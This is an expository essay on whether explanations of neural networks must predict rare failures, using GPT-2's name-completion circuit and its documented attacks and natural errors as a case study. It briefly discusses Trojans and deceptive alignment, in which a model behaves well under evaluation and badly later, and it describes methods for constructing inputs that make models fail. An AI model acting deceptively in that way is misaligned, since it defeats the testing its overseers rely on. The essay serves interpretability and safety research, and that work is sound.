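# Whether explaining typical behaviour should require predicting rare failures

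## The adversarial standard and the charge that it is too strict

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and an automatic training process adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good enough. No programmer writes the rules that the finished network follows, so people have to investigate it afterwards to learn how it arrives at its answers. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what a network does by finding the mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and the interactions between them that produce a behaviour.

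They disagree about what a person must be able to do with such an explanation before it counts as understanding. On one view, nobody understands a network until they can use what they know to predict or produce inputs on which it fails. Critics reply that this is stricter than the tests other sciences use, and that an account of how a network handles ordinary inputs can be entirely correct while implying nothing about strange ones. (Philosophers of science have a more general version of the quarrel, over whether explaining an event requires being able to predict it.)

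### Circuits and how researchers test them

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, puts most of its probability on two-digit numbers above 32, which are the sensible continuations. A mechanistic explanation of this ability identifies the components responsible and describes what each one passes to the next. In models like GPT-2, the components are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and small sub-networks, which process each position separately. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one task.

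Researchers usually find a circuit by studying the model on a narrow set of inputs. For the dates task, they took one sentence template and filled its gaps from fixed lists, with every entry equally likely. The studied distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, on which researchers built and tested an explanation. The frequencies matter as much as the range because a type of input that appears once in a million draws barely affects any average over the distribution.

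The main tool is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what depends on it. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works: if one neuron in an image classifier is the dog detector, the classifier should get worse at recognising dogs without it. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for the dates task by a method called resample ablation. They ran the model on a second, "corrupted" sentence whose year ends in 01 and recorded what each component contributed. Then they ran the original sentence but substituted the recorded contribution along every connection that the circuit leaves out, so that everything outside the circuit carried information about the wrong year.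 If the output still favours numbers above 32, the circuit is enough to perform the task.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or the circuit it names, reproduces what the full model does. It is hard to measure because ablating some components changes the conditions in which the rest operate. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to known circuits to produce rival candidates of equal size. They found that the usual faithfulness score can favour the candidate that reproduces the model's behaviour less well, so a high score is weaker evidence for a circuit than it appears.

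An explanation also has a stated scope, the inputs and conditions for which its authors say it holds. Some authors define this scope carefully. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under a bounded number of edits to the dataset behind it. The paper limits the guarantee to that dataset and that kind of edit, and warns against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model. Other authors define scope more loosely, and much of the argument depends on this difference.

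### From falsifiability to attack

The adversarial standard requires an explanation to enable its holder to predict or produce failures, including rare ones. This goes beyond ordinary practice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist for claims about circuits, covering sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, robustness on held-out data, comparison with null baselines and stability across random seeds. A researcher could satisfy every item without finding any input on which the model fails.

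The adversarial standard is motivated partly by past explanations of networks that looked right but were wrong. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Morcos and Leavitt, 2020) discusses two examples. One is saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. A map for a picture of a cat might highlight the ears, which seems to explain the classification. But when other researchers scrambled all of a model's weights, many of the methods produced nearly the same maps, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the model. Showing people saliency maps did not improve their predictions of what a network would do in one experiment, and improved them only slightly in another.

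In the second episode, one team found a single neuron in a text model that seemed to track whether a passage's sentiment was positive or negative. When a later team ablated the neuron, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely changed.

Morcos and Leavitt conclude that researchers can start from intuition but should not stop there, and they show how to make a hypothesis more testable in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague for any result to count against it. A strong version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity, and it is paired with a rival hypothesis that makes a different prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make falsifiability part of the definition of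 the field.

None of this yet amounts to the adversarial standard, because the curve hypothesis is about accuracy on an ordinary test set, and someone could have an explanation that passes that test without knowing where the network fails. Räuker and colleagues go beyond falsifiability and want an interpretation to let a person do something useful with the network, such as design new attacks, edit the network to change its behaviour predictably, or reverse-engineer it. They rank as weakest the evidence from someone looking at a picture of what excites a neuron and remarking that it looks like X. A checked prediction, for instance that the neuron responds more to images containing X, is better but still not ideal. They also favour a benchmark in which one party plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it with interpretability tools. The reason is that test sets already catch the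 failures they contain, so if looking inside a network has a distinctive benefit, it is presumably in finding other failures.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, argued more sharply in an interview with Filan (2023) that somebody who understands a network well enough to exploit it has understood it very well. Casper worries most about failures that ordinary testing misses. A Trojan is a weakness that an attacker implants by tampering with the training data, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. In deceptive alignment, a model similarly behaves well throughout training and evaluation but badly under some later condition. By assumption, no amount of sampling from normal inputs will reveal either one. Filan brought up a more encouraging case, in which researchers trained a program to beat the best Go-playing systems. The program played poorly in general,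 but a decent human player could study its games and copy the winning strategy. Filan took this as a good sign that people had understood something about the systems it beat.

Casper's remark implies that being able to exploit a network is enough to show that one understands it. The strict adversarial standard is the converse, that anyone who understands a network must be able to exploit it. This does not follow from the remark, and Casper did not insist on it, granting that basic and exploratory research is valuable even when its use is indirect.

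Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso come closer to the strict version. They write that nobody can claim truly to understand a model if the circuit behaves differently from it on some fraction of inputs, and that circuits meant for guarantees or safety-critical uses must describe the model on all inputs. Their best argument concerns how the inputs are selected. Suppose engineers edit a reward model, a network that scores another network's outputs during training, so that its scores match human values better. Training pushes the second network towards outputs that score highly. If the edit fails on some of the possible outputs, training may well push the network towards producing them, even if they would rarely turn up in a random sample.

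In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want interpretability claims to predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that. They propose testing an explanation on shifted data that leaves the supposed mechanism intact but breaks the shortcuts the model might be using instead. The demand looks most reasonable in one of their examples. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another did well on standard datasets by relying on crude syntactic cues, and failed once researchers built sentences on which those cues mislead. Someone who knew about such a cue could have predicted the failures.

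### Two objections

The first objection is that other fields value explanations that fall well short of this standard. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that biologists are undaunted by systems far less accessible than neural networks, which people built and can inspect completely. Epidemiologists need genetics and structural engineers need models of wind shear, though neither provides a list of every epidemic or collapse. Even Biderman and colleagues, who ask for predictions of failure, defend theories that are approximate and limited to one domain. Their main example is the scaling laws, which predict a language model's overall training error from its size and computing budget, and which laboratories use to plan training runs.

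Potts also suggests a division of labour. Somebody whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts writes, should spend heavily on adversarial behavioural testing, with large teams of people and AIs trying to expose weaknesses from the outside, and should treat interpretability as a long-term investment. If testers find the failures, explanations can be useful in other ways. But Potts expects the behavioural tests to break down eventually, as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. Anticipating failures would then depend on the explanations.

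The second objection is that an explanation of typical behaviour can be true even if it doesn't predict rare failures. Imagine a program that adds two numbers, except that when the first is 7,391,204 it prints zero. An engineer who traces the addition routine and describes it accurately has explained how the program adds, even though the description leaves out the exception, which is in a separate piece of code that ordinary inputs never reach. Neural networks may well contain such pieces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, and seven of its ten worst mismatches with the full model involved the same corrupted input. They take this to mean that some components outside the circuit play a strong role and perhaps become active only on certain inputs.

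Räuker and colleagues concede much of this objection. They write that an interpretation is valid only on the distribution where it was tested, and that extrapolating is risky. Commenters raised the same concern about *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay defending the attempt to understand networks fully. One, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with a good mechanistic explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. Another argued that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer.

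That second comment shows how hard the strict standard is to meet. Ruling out rare failures requires knowing every part that could interfere with an ability, not just the parts that produce it. The essay defends this extra work on the grounds that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of a warning before it stops working. It also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available measures of understanding.

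The appeal to scope works as a defence when researchers stated the limits of their explanation beforehand, but it is much weaker when they add them afterwards. If they may narrow the scope each time somebody finds a counterexample, no counterexample can count against the explanation, and it becomes unfalsifiable in the way Morcos and Leavitt complained about. Researchers claim too broad a scope fairly often. Biderman and colleagues note that most research on language processing studies models trained mainly on English but presents its findings as being about "language models".

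### Which failures, and what to do about them

How strict the standard is depends on which failures it covers. A natural error is a mistake on an input from the studied distribution, as when GPT-2 is given a sentence from the dates template and puts its probability on numbers that are too low. An off-distribution failure is a mistake on an input unlike those in the studied distribution, such as a sentence with its years in Roman numerals. An adversarial example is an input that someone constructed or searched for to make the system fail. The best-known ones come from work on image classifiers. Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* describes several types: ordinary photographs with slight changes to fine detail, nonsense images, and normal images with an apparently meaningless swatch added.

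The appeal to scope does not excuse an explanation that misses natural errors, because the explanation is supposed to cover those inputs. It is a good excuse for missing off-distribution failures, provided the authors originally set the same scope they now claim. Adversarial examples are hard to place inside or outside that scope. A photograph with a few imperceptible changes looks to a person like the pictures the explanation was about, but a camera would be unlikely to produce it. The categories can also overlap. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for bad inputs among ordinary sentences from the original tasks, and when such a search finds a mistake by the model itself, that mistake is both an adversarial example and a natural error.

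The standard also combines three demands of different difficulty. The first is to say that failures exist, without saying where. For example, if a network has to store more facts than it has room for, we can know that it will garble some of them without knowing which. The second demand requires a more informative explanation, because it is to say when failures occur. An engineer who knows the load at which a beam gives way can do this without breaking any beams. The third is to produce an actual input on which the system fails.

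Blind trial and error can produce a failing input, and whoever finds one that way may not know why it works. Casper allows that knowing which class of inputs fools a network is already something like an interpretation, though perhaps not a rich or mechanistic one. When a failing input is used to judge an explanation, what matters is whether the explanation guided the search. Correctly predicting when failures will occur is probably better evidence of understanding than finding an attack by chance.

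### The average and the maximum

Behind much of the disagreement is a choice between two ways of scoring an explanation. Write $M(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, $E(x)$ for the output that the explanation predicts, and $d$ for some measure of the difference between them. The average disagreement over a studied distribution $P$ is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[d(M(x),E(x))\big] = \sum_{x} P(x)\, d(M(x),E(x)),$$

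so each input counts in proportion to its frequency. The worst-case disagreement over a set $X$ of inputs is

$$W = \max_{x \in X} d(M(x),E(x)),$$

and frequency drops out altogether. Most published faithfulness scores are of the first kind. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by defining the reported quantity as an expected score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so that a reader can at least see what the average covers. In the strictest version of the adversarial standard, $W$ is the measure that matters and $X$ is every possible input.

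The two can come apart almost completely. Let $d$ be 0 when the explanation predicts the model's answer and 1 when it does not. Suppose the model answers correctly except on one input in 100,000, and suppose the explanation, which describes only how the model gets things right, predicts the correct answer every time. Then

$$A = \frac{99{,}999 \times 0 + 1 \times 1}{100{,}000} = 0.00001.$$

The explanation agrees with the model 99.999% of the time, but it misses every failure, and $W$ equals 1, the worst possible score.

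Ordinary testing would probably miss this. A researcher who checks 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no disagreement, and needs roughly 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Whether the gap matters depends on how many inputs the model handles and whether anyone attacks it. Over a billion such inputs, the model will fail about 10,000 times, and an attacker who knows one of the bad inputs can make it fail whenever they like.

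Real circuits do far worse than this on average, and their worst cases are worse again. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_{y} M(y)\,\log\frac{M(y)}{C(y)},$$

where $M(y)$ and $C(y)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to a next word $y$. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and large when the circuit gives little probability to words the model favours. Over a million pairs of original and corrupted inputs, the dates circuit had a mean divergence of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. For the Python circuit the mean was 3.91 and the maximum 12.07.

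A large divergence does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. In the ten worst cases for the dates circuit, the circuit and the model still had the same most likely continuation. The mismatch is largest when the original year is very late in the century, leaving few valid continuations, and the corrupted year is very early, a pattern that a person could have foreseen. The Python circuit's worst cases were harder to anticipate.

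Those maxima are only the largest values in a sample. Since nobody can run a language model on every possible text, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many random inputs are needed to bound a high percentile instead. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, at the margin they chose, takes 31,236 independent samples. That is feasible, but the bound leaves out the worst thousandth of inputs, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs could fall entirely within that thousandth. A more thorough search may find a larger disagreement, but showing that no larger one exists would require checking every input in $X$ or proving a bound that holds for all of them.

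## A circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences with a name

One of the most studied circuits in any language model lets GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the parts of the model responsible and used what they learned to make it fail, so their explanation has already been tested against a version of the adversarial standard. Other researchers have since tested the explanation on new kinds of sentence, searched for its worst cases, and checked whether it accounts for the mistakes GPT-2 makes on inputs that weren't designed to cause them.

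In these sentences the giver's name appears twice, and the correct completion is the other name, the recipient's. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates, each in both orders of the names, with random first names, places and objects. They then measured the difference between the two names' logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the recipient's logit exceeded the giver's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The recipient's logit was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

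### How the circuit works

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each word, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every earlier word. It then takes information mainly from the words whose keys match best, which researchers call attending to those words. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues summarise what these heads do together as a three-step rule: find all the names so far, remove any name that appears more than once, and output the one that remains.

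The circuit detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Earlier heads have already recorded, at the word after the first "John", that "John" preceded it, and the induction heads attend to that word.

At the last word of the prompt, "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the signal that the name is repeated. They change the queries of later heads so that the queries match "John" less well. Three name-mover heads then attend to a name, mostly "Mary" because of the inhibition, and raise its logit.

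Much of the evidence comes from a technique called path patching. Wang and colleagues ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's output along a chosen path with its output for a version of the sentence containing three different names. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, that path matters. They also passed names through the weights of the name movers, and the same name came out among the top five words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

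The inhibition heads turned out to transmit both the repeated name and the place where it first appeared. Let $p$ be 1 if the signal about position is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 if the signal about the name itself is intact, unrelated or reversed. Wang and colleagues found that

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

so position counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, GPT-2 preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

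Some heads do not fit the three-step rule. Two negative name movers lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers matter mostly when the main name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the ability to disappear.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over sentences containing three different names. They left the small sub-networks between the attention layers running. Write $F(M)$ for the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit. Then

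$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 0.87.$$

The circuit recovers 87% of the model's average score. This figure is a ratio of two averages, so a circuit could do well on it while being overconfident on some sentences and underconfident on others.

Wang and colleagues also applied a harder test, called completeness. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the two scores differ, they found differences as large as 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. They reported that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

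### The failure it predicted

If GPT-2 finds the recipient by suppressing the name that appears twice, it should make more errors when the recipient's name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two original sentences. GPT-2 then assigned the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference between the two names fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

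Any extra sentence might disturb the model, so they ran a control in which the inserted sentence repeated the giver's name. Errors fell slightly, to 0.4%. The explanation implies this, since a third "John" only makes it clearer which name to suppress.

This is a success for the explanation, because it guided the search to a class of inputs and correctly predicted the direction of the effect in both conditions. One of the researchers came up with the attack after only about an hour's thought. But Wang and colleagues say the examples are simple enough that somebody could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They also do not fully understand why the examples work. The inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the sentences they had analysed.

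Taken literally, the three-step rule removes both names and leaves nothing to output, so a model following it would have to guess and would be wrong about half the time. GPT-2's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, which is still well below half, and the rule doesn't explain why.

### When the rule should fail but the model succeeds

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues investigated that puzzle in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their sentences resemble those in the original attack, but the addition ("Mary was happy") completes the opening sentence instead of standing alone. GPT-2 preferred the recipient about 89% of the time. Even when they added another clause, so that "Mary" appeared three times and "John" twice, the average logit difference stayed positive, at 1.23.

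They then ran the circuit by itself on the same sentences, and it did better than the full model. Its logit difference was 1.29 times the model's when "Mary" appeared twice and 2.59 times when "Mary" appeared three times. If the circuit implemented the rule, it should have failed on these sentences.

The extra success comes from the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the original circuit, only the second "John" connects to the duplicate-detecting heads, because connections from other words had little effect on the original sentences. Isolating the circuit cuts those other connections, so the heads don't detect the repeated "Mary". The inhibition heads then suppress only "John", and the circuit gives the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the giver's second appearance.

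They next looked for the circuit that the full model uses on the new sentences. It contained all 26 original heads, plus ten connections carrying information from the second "Mary". The model's average logit difference was also higher when the recipient came first (about 2.8) than when the giver did (1.2), and the researchers traced part of this to one early head that favours whichever name appears first. So Wang and colleagues had identified the right heads, but their three-step summary was too simple, because it rules out both repeated names, while the heads weigh them against each other.

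A test from August 2026 put the second "Mary" in a less conspicuous place. It compared sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with otherwise identical sentences in which the park had a neutral name such as "Cedar". Over 128 matched pairs, repeating the name lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5% and the logit difference by only 0.23 on average.

| Test | Where the additional word appears | Giver preferred |
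|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary sentences | No addition | 0.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, control | Giver's name, in an extra sentence | 0.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, attack | Recipient's name, in an extra sentence | 23.4% |
| Nainani and colleagues | Recipient's name, in an extra clause | about 11% |
| August 2026, control | Neutral word, in the name of a place | 4.6% |
| August 2026, matched test | Recipient's name, in the name of a place | 5.5% |

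In the two more damaging tests, the added "Mary" is a person and the grammatical subject of a clause, like the second "John", but in the August test it is only part of a place name. The duplicate-token heads still direct more than half of their attention from the "Mary" in "Mary Park" back to the real Mary, compared with almost none when the word is "Cedar". But most of the inhibition heads continue to attend to the second "John", so detecting the repeated "Mary" has little effect on the answer.

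This suggests that the attack works to the extent that the inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary". The comparison is loose, since the three tests used different templates and the August experimenter did not intervene on the heads to check. Still, it points to a gap in the original explanation. Wang and colleagues list the inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they do not understand, and those patterns seem to determine which kinds of repetition cause errors.

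### The circuit's worst cases

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched only ordinary sentences for those on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. As in the dates task, they used resample ablation, this time with corrupted sentences built from the same kind of template but with three different names. They paired each of 1,000 original sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed a Kullback–Leibler divergence for each of the million pairs.

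The mean divergence was 5.15, well above the figures for the dates and Python circuits, and the maximum was 14.64. One pair in a hundred exceeded 9.25. In the worst case the original sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them".

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst cases involved romantic objects. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. The ten worst pairs support this only partly. Four involve a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball. The whole sample supports it better, since results are especially bad for kisses and necklaces, though they are also bad for some other objects. The dataset had only eight objects, so it is hard to tell whether romance is the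 relevant category.

One might object that the test is unfair because the ablation scrambles much more than the names. The original sentence can be about a kiss at a restaurant and the corrupted one about a snack in a garden. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that, according to the published explanation, the circuit finds the recipient by a method that does not depend on the object or the place. If that is right, scrambling them should not make the circuit perform worse.

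They also ran a milder version in which the two sentences share their object and place. The mean divergence dropped to 0.59, so most of the earlier mismatch came from the scrambled context. The maximum was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In each of the ten worst examples they list for this version, GPT-2 gives the recipient's name and the circuit repeats the giver's. These are ordinary sentences that GPT-2 completes correctly, but the circuit would lead someone to expect an error.

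### The model's own mistakes

A search like this finds cases where the explanation fails, but it does not show whether the explanation covers GPT-2's own errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They generated 100,000 sentences by the standard method and found 884 natural errors, in which GPT-2 rated the giver's name as more likely than the recipient's.

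They then measured how often each circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong. There are only two candidate answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error gives the correct name. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and three found by the automatic methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The table gives the results when average values replace everything outside the circuit.

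| Circuit | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

On 85% of the sentences that GPT-2 gets wrong, the hand-found circuit gives the right answer. A coin toss would reproduce more of the errors. But errors make up only 0.88% of the sentences, so this barely affects the circuit's overall agreement with the model:

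$$0.9912 \times 99.5\% + 0.0088 \times 15.2\% \approx 98.62\% + 0.13\% \approx 98.8\%.$$

Agreement of 98.8% is lower than the 99.1% that someone who knew nothing about the inside of GPT-2 would get by predicting that it always names the recipient. Overall agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a circuit explains errors. Geng and colleagues also tested the published circuit on only 100 sentences, reporting 99.00% agreement, and a sample of that size contains fewer than one natural error on average.

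GPT-2 might make most of its errors when the two names are nearly tied, where any small inaccuracy in a circuit could flip the answer. To test whether this explains why the circuits agree less with the model's wrong answers than with its right ones, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by almost the same margin, which they could do for 805 of the 884 errors. On the matched sentences, the hand-found circuit agreed with 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones, so near ties account for only a few points of the gap. They account for more of it in the EAP-IG circuit, whose agreement on right answers fell to 81.9%, but a gap of almost 40 points remained.

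The choice of ablation also matters. When Zhang and colleagues used values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the hand-found circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors. It also reproduced fewer of the right answers (91.2%), so part of the improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes of every kind.

Showing the automatic methods more errors doesn't help much either. All three are already designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Some other attempts did no better than adding a constant to the giver's logit, which reproduces some errors but doesn't explain them.

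A circuit can pass this test. On the task of completing Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. On multiple-choice science questions, matching by margin shrank some of the gaps considerably. So the very poor reproduction of errors is partly specific to the name task, where the model is rarely wrong.

### What the circuit leaves out

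Zhang and colleagues next looked for the missing parts. Starting from the circuit found by hand, they added heads at particular word positions whenever this reproduced more of GPT-2's errors without losing many right answers. Their final version has 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 got wrong, the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on the right answers.

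Adding parts to a circuit tends to bring it closer to the full model in any case, so they compared the result with random additions of a similar structure. These reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's scores towards the giver, by enough to lose the same number of right answers, reproduced only 20%. The chosen additions evidently contain something specific to the errors. (On a further 5,200 sentences the loss of right answers was 0.85 percentage points, more than the limit of 0.5 that the researchers had set themselves.)

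The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of GPT-2's errors than the smaller one but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement with GPT-2 rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%. Overall agreement alone gives almost no reason to prefer the larger circuit, even though it accounts for five times as many of GPT-2's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how the additions produce the 137 recovered errors. Much of the effect comes from the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 wrongly answers "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the bone to the inhibition heads. This changes the inhibition heads' signal, which makes the name movers attend more to the giver. When the researchers put only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as GPT-2 on 120 of the 137 sentences.

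They also replaced the information that the added heads take from the object with what those heads would have taken from the word "snack", and changed nothing else. This restored the right answer in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the output of the inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those answers were wrong again. So the object affects the answer largely through the inhibition step, though nobody has established what about a bone makes the difference.

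The additions also change how the model represents the recipient's name. Five heads in the first layer alter the keys at that name, so that the ordinary name movers attend to it less and the negative name movers attend to it more. Both changes favour the giver. Altering those keys alone in the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These findings are consistent with those of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who had used different methods and also concluded that the object matters when it should not. A third study gives a reason for caution about such patterns. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted GPT-2 as correct only if the first word it produced was the recipient's name, a stricter test than preferring one name to the other. GPT-2 passed on 79.7% of 300 sentences. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences where the object was "the keys"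 and on 7.5% of the sentences with the other seven objects.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an internal feature, apparently representing cryptographic keys, that was active almost only on those sentences. The feature predicted where GPT-2 would fail, but the obvious explanation, that the model was confusing two senses of the word, seems to have been wrong. When they removed the feature, accuracy on those sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. With different random samples, the failure rate stayed high, but a different feature usually predicted failure best.

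### Whether the misses count against the explanation

The attack with two Marys uses a kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues did not use to build their circuit, so they could reasonably have said nothing about it. The natural errors, however, occur on sentences made from the same templates, names, places and objects as the ones they did use. Wang and colleagues did not filter out the sentences that GPT-2 gets wrong, so their average scores include these errors.

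A defender could say that the explanation is about how GPT-2 performs the task, and that GPT-2 isn't performing the task when it gets the answer wrong. Some later papers limit their scope this way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) kept only sentences that the model completes correctly. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits only for correct answers, and found that the circuits differ systematically with the format of the sentence. An explanation limited to correct answers cannot be faulted for missing errors, but it is not a description of how the model chooses between two names in general, because nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the model will choose correctly.

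*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection, that agreement on a single input reveals little about whether a circuit and a model use the same algorithm, because two quite different procedures can happen to give the same answer. This is a good reason not to conclude much from one sentence, but it is a weaker objection to a rate measured over 884 errors. Zhang and colleagues accept the related point that a good explanation must reproduce errors, but that reproducing them is not enough to make an explanation good.

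Missing these errors seems to be a fault in the original circuit explanation, not only a limit on its scope. In the adding program described earlier, the exception was separate from the addition routine, but GPT-2's recovered errors mostly pass through the same inhibition heads and name movers that produce its right answers. The explanation omits some of the information that those heads receive. It also implies that the object plays no part in choosing the name, which is false for many of these sentences.

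The explanation is mainly at fault for what it omits. Every test has found the 26 heads doing roughly the jobs that Wang and colleagues described, and they had warned that the circuit was incomplete. The three-step rule has more serious faults, because it is wrong about sentences with two repeated names and doesn't account for the influence of the word "bone".

An explanation of success can also help with failures in a way that none of these tests measures. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied the same task in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They found the part of its internal state that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. For each new sentence, they copied that part of the state into the model's processing of other sentences and checked whether the answers changed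 as they should. If not, they predicted that the model would get the new sentence wrong.

They scored the method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary sentences it scored 0.999, compared with 0.935 for the model's own confidence. When they took the names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Confidence then scored 0.767, while the method based on the mechanism scored 0.997. The method can identify failures on unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, using only what was learned from successes. But it requires running the model on each sentence first, so it can't identify in advance which sentences are likely to cause failures.

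## Image classifiers fooled by small changes

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit by running GPT-2 on thousands of sentences, so their explanation depended on which sentences they chose. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues worked from a network's weights instead. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, rewrote the networks' calculations as sets of visible patterns, and used those patterns to design changes that would make the networks misread a digit.

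### From weights to attacks

Most networks pass each weighted sum of their inputs through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes it hard to trace how a particular input affects the output. A bilinear layer has no such function and multiplies two weighted sums together instead. For an image $x$, written as a list of pixel values, unit $a$ of the layer computes

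$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(r_a \cdot x),$$

where $w_a$ and $r_a$ are lists of weights. Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of pixels, so the network's score for a digit depends only on how much each pair counts for or against that digit. A standard piece of linear algebra turns the table of pairs into a simpler sum,

$$s(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern of pixel weights that a person can view as an image. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is positive if matching the pattern counts towards the digit and negative if it counts against it.

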